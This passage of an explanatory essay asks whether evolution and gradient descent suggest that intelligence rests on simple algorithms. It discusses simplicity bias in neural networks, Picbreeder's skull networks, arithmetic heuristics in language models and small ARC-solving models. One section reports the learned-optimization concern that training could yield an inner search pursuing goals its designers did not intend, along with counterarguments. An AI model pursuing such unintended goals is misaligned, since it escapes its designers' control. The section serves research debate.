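These figures describe what evolution used, which may be far more than is needed to produce intelligence. Much of selection acted on things other than intelligence, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Greater intelligence also takes energy and slows growth, and an animal likely to die young has little time to benefit from learning. Evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it gets stuck where every small change makes an organism less fit. An engineer could avoid some of this waste, for example by setting a series of gradually harder intelligence tests.

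Shulman and Bostrom could not say how much this would save, but suggested it might take 5, 10 or 25 zeros off the estimate. That range is too wide to support a conclusion. Taking 25 zeros off the upper estimate leaves 10¹⁹, only a thousand times the 2012 record, but taking off five leaves 10³⁹.

A goal doesn't always make a search easier, either. Lenski's digital organisms never evolved the operation EQU when the researchers rewarded only EQU, but often did when simpler operations also earned a reward. An engineer who aims at general intelligence has to know which intermediate abilities to reward, and evolution's history is only a rough guide to them.

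Evolution's lack of a goal also limits what we can infer from the brain's design. A feature of the brain may be there because it helps with intelligence, because it helped an ancestral fish breathe, or because other parts came to depend on it. So engineers can't tell from its presence alone whether they need to copy it.

### Luck that every observer shares

Intelligence may also have evolved on Earth by a fluke. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever produces it. Even then, anyone who asked how easily intelligence evolves would be living on a planet where it had evolved, so our own evolution can't by itself show that intelligence evolves easily.

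Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or 1,000 if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you reason as if you were randomly chosen from the people who exist. Everyone is in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1% are after tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. Under the *self-indication assumption*, your existence is also evidence that there are many people. That makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you learn your room number, and learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms makes the odds even again.

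The self-indication assumption multiplies the odds that intelligence evolves easily by about 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because there would be that many more observers like us if it did. Hardly any biological evidence could outweigh this. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if we gave any chance at all to the universe containing infinitely many observers like us, the same reasoning would make us certain that it does. Readers who find this unacceptable have to rely on the details of Earth's history.

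Complex behaviour evolved more than once. Our last common ancestor with octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use, and crows and elephants also became clever independently of us. We were bound to find intelligence in our own ancestry, but not in these other animals, so their intelligence is evidence against an extremely unlikely step between the first nervous systems and brains like a crow's. The nervous system could still have been a fluke, since all these animals inherited it, and so could the step from a crow's abilities to ours.

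The timing of our evolution is also evidence of how many unlikely steps it took. A step is "hard" if it would take longer, on average, than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets that complete *n* hard steps in time, each step could have happened at almost any point in the habitable period, so the chance that the last one falls within the first fraction *x* of the period is *xⁿ*. Earth is about 80% of the way through its habitable period. With seven hard steps, 21% of successful planets would have finished by this stage. With 20 steps it would be about 1%, and with 100 about two in ten billion. Hundreds of hard steps are therefore implausible, though even one step could be almost impossibly rare. Shulman and Bostrom argue that at most one hard step is likely to have happened since our lineage split from the chimpanzees'.

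None of this measures how simple intelligence is. In their scenario of easy evolution, Shulman and Bostrom assume that there are many simple algorithms that are easy to discover. But a mechanism can be easy to evolve without being short, as the long programs that performed EQU show, and a much shorter mechanism may never evolve if no series of useful steps leads to it.

### Gradient descent and selection

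Engineers train most AI systems today with *gradient descent* rather than simulated evolution. A neural network's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that set the strength of its connections. Gradient descent calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the network's error on some examples, adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this many times.

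Like natural selection, gradient descent takes small steps from its current position without foresight, but the gradient provides much better information about which step to take. In a network with a million parameters, a small random change typically affects the error about a thousandth as much as a gradient step of the same size, and it makes the error worse about half the time.

Selection also changes genes, which specify how a brain grows and learns, while gradient descent changes the network itself. CuriousApe11 (2023), in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, therefore suggests comparing gradient descent with learning inside a brain. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, agreed in reply that evolution mostly designs a learning procedure. He noted that others, such as the psychologist Steven Pinker, think learning within a lifetime matters less.

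Gradient descent doesn't penalise length the way a cell's energy budget does. The programmer fixes the number of parameters in advance, and the score is the same whether or not the network needs them all. If trained networks turn out to be simple, it's probably because simple behaviour is easier to find.

### A preference for simple functions

Ard Louis's group in Oxford, which studies simplicity bias in biology, has found it in neural networks too. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) describes small networks that take seven binary digits and output 0 or 1. The 128 possible inputs allow 2¹²⁸ possible *functions*, or complete lists of outputs. When the researchers set the parameters at random, the functions that appeared most often all had short descriptions.

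That did not prove that the bias helps networks to learn, because the researchers couldn't change it to see the effect. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) did so in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, using a type of artificial neuron for which drawing the starting parameters from a wider range weakens the bias. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set perfectly, and picking one at random predicts the other answers no better than tossing a coin. Networks with the usual bias predicted simple functions well, while those with the weaker bias did significantly worse. Both did badly on very complex functions.

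The weaker bias still made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average one, but this was not enough, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra digit of description length, *K*. If each function has a probability proportional to 2^(−*K*), the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely. If the probability is proportional to 2^(−0.9*K*) instead, functions with *K* = 120 are together about 1,000 times as likely as those with *K* = 20. A learner that fits its examples will then usually do so with a function that is too complicated.

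Mingard and colleagues predicted the results of training quite well from just two things: how often random parameters produce functions of each complexity, and how well such functions fit the data. Much of the preference for simplicity therefore seems to exist before gradient descent begins. They saw similar patterns in networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs, though these networks were too large for the full calculation. They expect that much of the success of large language models comes from other biases, which the training method introduces.

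Description length here refers to the list of answers. A network can produce a simple list through a very roundabout calculation, just as an evolved program can take thousands of instructions to print a row of zeros.

### The same picture from two different networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) examines the insides of pairs of networks that behave identically. Each network takes a point's coordinates and outputs its colour, so running it on every point draws a picture. Each neuron's output can also be drawn as a picture, which makes the calculation easy to follow.

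One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing parents from 15 images at a time. These networks started small and occasionally gained neurons or connections. The researchers rearranged each one into regular layers without changing what it computed. They then gave a second network the same layout but random parameters, and trained it by gradient descent to copy the first network's image.

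Their main example is a picture of a skull. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears early and lasts through the later layers, and different neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. Adjusting a single connection can change the height of the mouth or make the skull wink. The trained network draws the same skull, but its 12 inner layers are a patchwork in which the two sides never match, and adjusting a connection usually distorts the whole image. Kumar and colleagues call this a *fractured entangled representation* because the network handles one regularity with several separate mechanisms (fractured) and mixes features that should be independent (entangled).

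This doesn't contradict Mingard's result, because both networks compute the same function. They compute it by different mechanisms, which affects what each network can easily become. A mutation or a little more training could turn the evolved skull into another plausible face, but would probably spoil the other network's skull.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to gradient descent, which had to copy a picture chosen in advance. On Picbreeder, a visitor noticed a skull that an existing network had already drawn, so it was certain to be a picture that small networks can reach by gradual steps. The visitors' liking for symmetry also influenced the result. The skull's ancestors were symmetrical, and then face-like, long before any of them looked like a skull.

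The fixed target may matter more than the method. Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley, one of Kumar's co-authors, had earlier used Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm to evolve networks towards particular Picbreeder images, without people choosing the parents. The resulting networks had significantly more neurons and connections than the ones people had bred. Natural selection has no fixed target, but it also lacks people's taste for symmetry, so Picbreeder can't show that biological evolution produces orderly brains.

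*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), a follow-up, suggests that learning algorithms usually produce disordered networks because orderly ones are rare among the networks that solve a given problem. Selection is likewise more likely to produce a messy mechanism when many genotypes encode one and few encode a neat one that works equally well. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) tries to make orderly networks more likely by adding a second training goal, learned from the regular patterns inside Picbreeder networks, that rewards similar regularity.

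### Arithmetic by many partial rules

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same kind of disorder. In their test, GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers every time, but always got the total wrong for the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. It may have a single procedure for addition, or its separate procedures may just cover more cases.

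Studies of the networks' internal workings give better evidence. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) reports that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". Many neurons each apply a partial rule, such as favouring answers within a certain range or answers with certain final digits, and the combination usually gives the right result. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found something similar when they traced how a Claude model adds 36 and 59. One path estimates that the answer is around 92, another computes that the last digit must be 5, and the model combines the two to get 95.

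Schoolchildren learn a shorter rule, which is to add the digits from right to left and carry. But its steps must be done one after another, and a network has only a fixed number of layers. Many partial rules applied in parallel take more parameters but fewer steps, so they may suit the network better. They are also more likely to fail on unusual problems, such as arithmetic in base 9, where language models make many more errors than in ordinary arithmetic.

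Trained networks aren't always disordered. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that small networks of the type used in language models, trained on sequences generated by several processes at once, learned to track each process separately rather than every combination of their states. In one experiment, the combined representation varied in 242 dimensions and the separate one in only 10, which is what five processes with three states each would give (3⁵ − 1 = 242 and 5 × 2 = 10). But the researchers had designed the processes to be separable, and much of the text that language models are trained on doesn't divide so neatly.

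### Would training produce a compact search?

Some AI safety researchers expect training to produce a network that contains a general search procedure. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued that good performance on a varied task may require very complicated behaviour, while training tends to favour simple solutions. A procedure that works out what to do in each situation can be much shorter than a list of what to do in all of them, as in Baum's example of computer chess. Hubinger and colleagues were concerned that such a network might search for ways to achieve a goal its designers did not intend.

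*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* replies that this argument ignores how much computation the search takes to run. The shortest program for sorting a list may be one that shuffles it at random until it happens to be in order, but it would take far too long to finish. A network can do only a fixed amount of computation for each answer. The essay's example is a network that runs 50 steps in sequence with 100 million multiplications in each, or five billion in all. If judging one chess position takes a million multiplications, the network can judge 5,000. With 30 legal moves at each turn, it could look two moves ahead (900 positions) but not three (27,000). It might do better to use all its computation to judge the current position well.

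On this view, the instructions for a brain have to fit into a small genome, which put pressure on evolution to favour compact search, and gradient descent is under no such pressure. According to the essay, training may still produce search on tasks without shortcuts, such as solving random mazes.

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, objected that the essay's idea of search is too narrow. People solving a hard problem consider few complete solutions and spend most of their effort on subproblems and analogies, and they can do this for almost any goal. Such a general method could be short and require little computation. Another commenter argued that behaviour with a short description takes up more of the space of possible parameters, so training is more likely to find it. Mingard's results support this for behaviour. But the case for inner search also requires the mechanism to be simple,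 and the skull networks show that simple behaviour can come from a complicated mechanism.

The fixed budget has also become less of a limit. Recent language models write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and each word they write involves another pass through the network. They can therefore use these steps to do a search that would not fit into a single pass, whether or not their parameters contain a compact procedure for it.

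### Byrnes's case against the analogy

Byrnes rejects evolution as a model of how people will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can learn and reason about as broadly as a person. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he defines the analogy by three features. An automated outer process searches for an inner algorithm, the outer process does most of the design work, and the inner algorithm is intelligent on its own once the search ends. He expects AGI to involve only two of these features, because either people will design the inner algorithm and use the search just to adjust a few settings, or the outer process will have to keep running while the system works.

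He prefers to compare the genome to the code that programmers write to train a network. Learning during a lifetime then corresponds to training, the adult mind to the trained network, and evolution to the programmers.

Byrnes's main argument is that automated search works well for algorithms that run quickly but are too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. It suits learning procedures less well, because running one can occupy a supercomputer for weeks, and Byrnes thinks the procedure itself rests on a few simple principles, such as that things seen before will probably appear again. If each trial took a year, a decade of searching would produce ten results, and programmers would learn more by studying each one.

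He also expects automatically designed procedures to run slowly. A search over large networks can in principle find any algorithm, but it has to build each one out of the operations that networks perform. An algorithm that needs to sort a list may do so by multiplying large tables of numbers, although the chip could sort the list directly in a fraction of the time. Engineers who understood what the network was doing could replace that part. People did something similar with the program that became the Lion optimiser, shortening its roundabout calculation of a number's sign to a single function.

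If Byrnes is right, the learning procedure is simple enough for people to write, and the complexity is in what it learns. But he infers that the procedure is simple largely from the ones people have already invented. People can only invent procedures they can understand, so these would look simple even if the best procedures weren't.

### Searching for the learning procedure

The computer scientist Jeff Clune, also one of Kumar's co-authors, proposed in 2019 that much more of an AI's design should be found by a search process. His *AI-generating algorithms* would search for the network's layout, the learning procedure and the training tasks. He accepted that this would take a great deal of computing but thought it might still be faster than having people find all the necessary parts and fit them together. Generating new tasks would also avoid a fixed target, and the lack of one was the main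 difference between Picbreeder and ordinary training.

When Byrnes wrote his essay, he could say that people had designed every well-known learning algorithm, but in 2025 Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind published one that a computer had discovered. It is a rule for reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error from rewards. Many simulated agents learned to play 57 Atari video games, and the system adjusted their learning rule to raise their scores. It did this after every few updates rather than waiting for an agent to finish learning, which avoids the very slow trials that Byrnes had in mind. The rule did better than the leading hand-designed ones on those games and also worked well on games that weren't used to discover it. A rule developed on a wider range of games did better still on unfamiliar ones.

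People still chose the agents' networks, the rule's inputs and the kind of output it gives, so the search did only part of the design. The discovered rule is also a neural network, while a textbook rule fits on a line or two. Since the search rewarded high scores and not brevity, we can't tell from it whether an equally good short rule exists.

### Very small and very large models

Other researchers have looked for compact solutions by making the network small. In 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, at a Samsung laboratory in Montreal, described the Tiny Recursive Model, which has only seven million parameters. It applies a two-layer network repeatedly to improve a draft answer. With four layers, it did worse on hard Sudoku puzzles because it overfitted the 1,000 training puzzles.

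She also tested it on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule and the solver must apply it to a new grid. It solved about 45% of them, more than many language models with thousands of times as many parameters. When the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested it on puzzles that aren't public, it solved 40%, at about $1.76 per puzzle.

Isaac Liao and Albert Gu took compactness further in the same year with CompressARC, a network with 76,000 parameters and no previous training. For each puzzle, it starts afresh, looks for the shortest description of the given grids, and uses that description to fill in the missing one. It solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles. Minimising description length is therefore enough to find some of the rules, although Liao and Gu had built useful assumptions into the network, such as that a rule usually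 still works if the colours are swapped.

By 2026, large general models had overtaken these systems on the same benchmark. The ARC Prize Foundation's verified results include 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $0.52 per puzzle, and 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The Google model solved more than twice as many puzzles as the Tiny Recursive Model for less than a third of the price. That price leaves out the enormous expense of training the large model, whereas the small one has to train on the examples from each new set of puzzles. But the large model can also write programs and answer questions about history, while the Tiny Recursive Model can do only the kind of puzzle it has trained on.

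The small models show that a short program can do a narrow kind of reasoning well if it uses enough computing on each problem, but general intelligence may still need a much larger program. We can't infer that it does from the size of the large models, because many of their parameters store facts, and others may duplicate one another as the two halves of the trained skull do.

The procedure that trains a large model is much shorter than the model. Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT, a program for training a small language model, has about 600 lines of code, although it relies on large software libraries, and leading models need far more code to coordinate thousands of chips. Leading models also learn from trillions of words, while a child has heard roughly 100 million by the age of 13. Nobody knows how much code it would take to write down the procedure that lets a human brain learn from so much less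 language.
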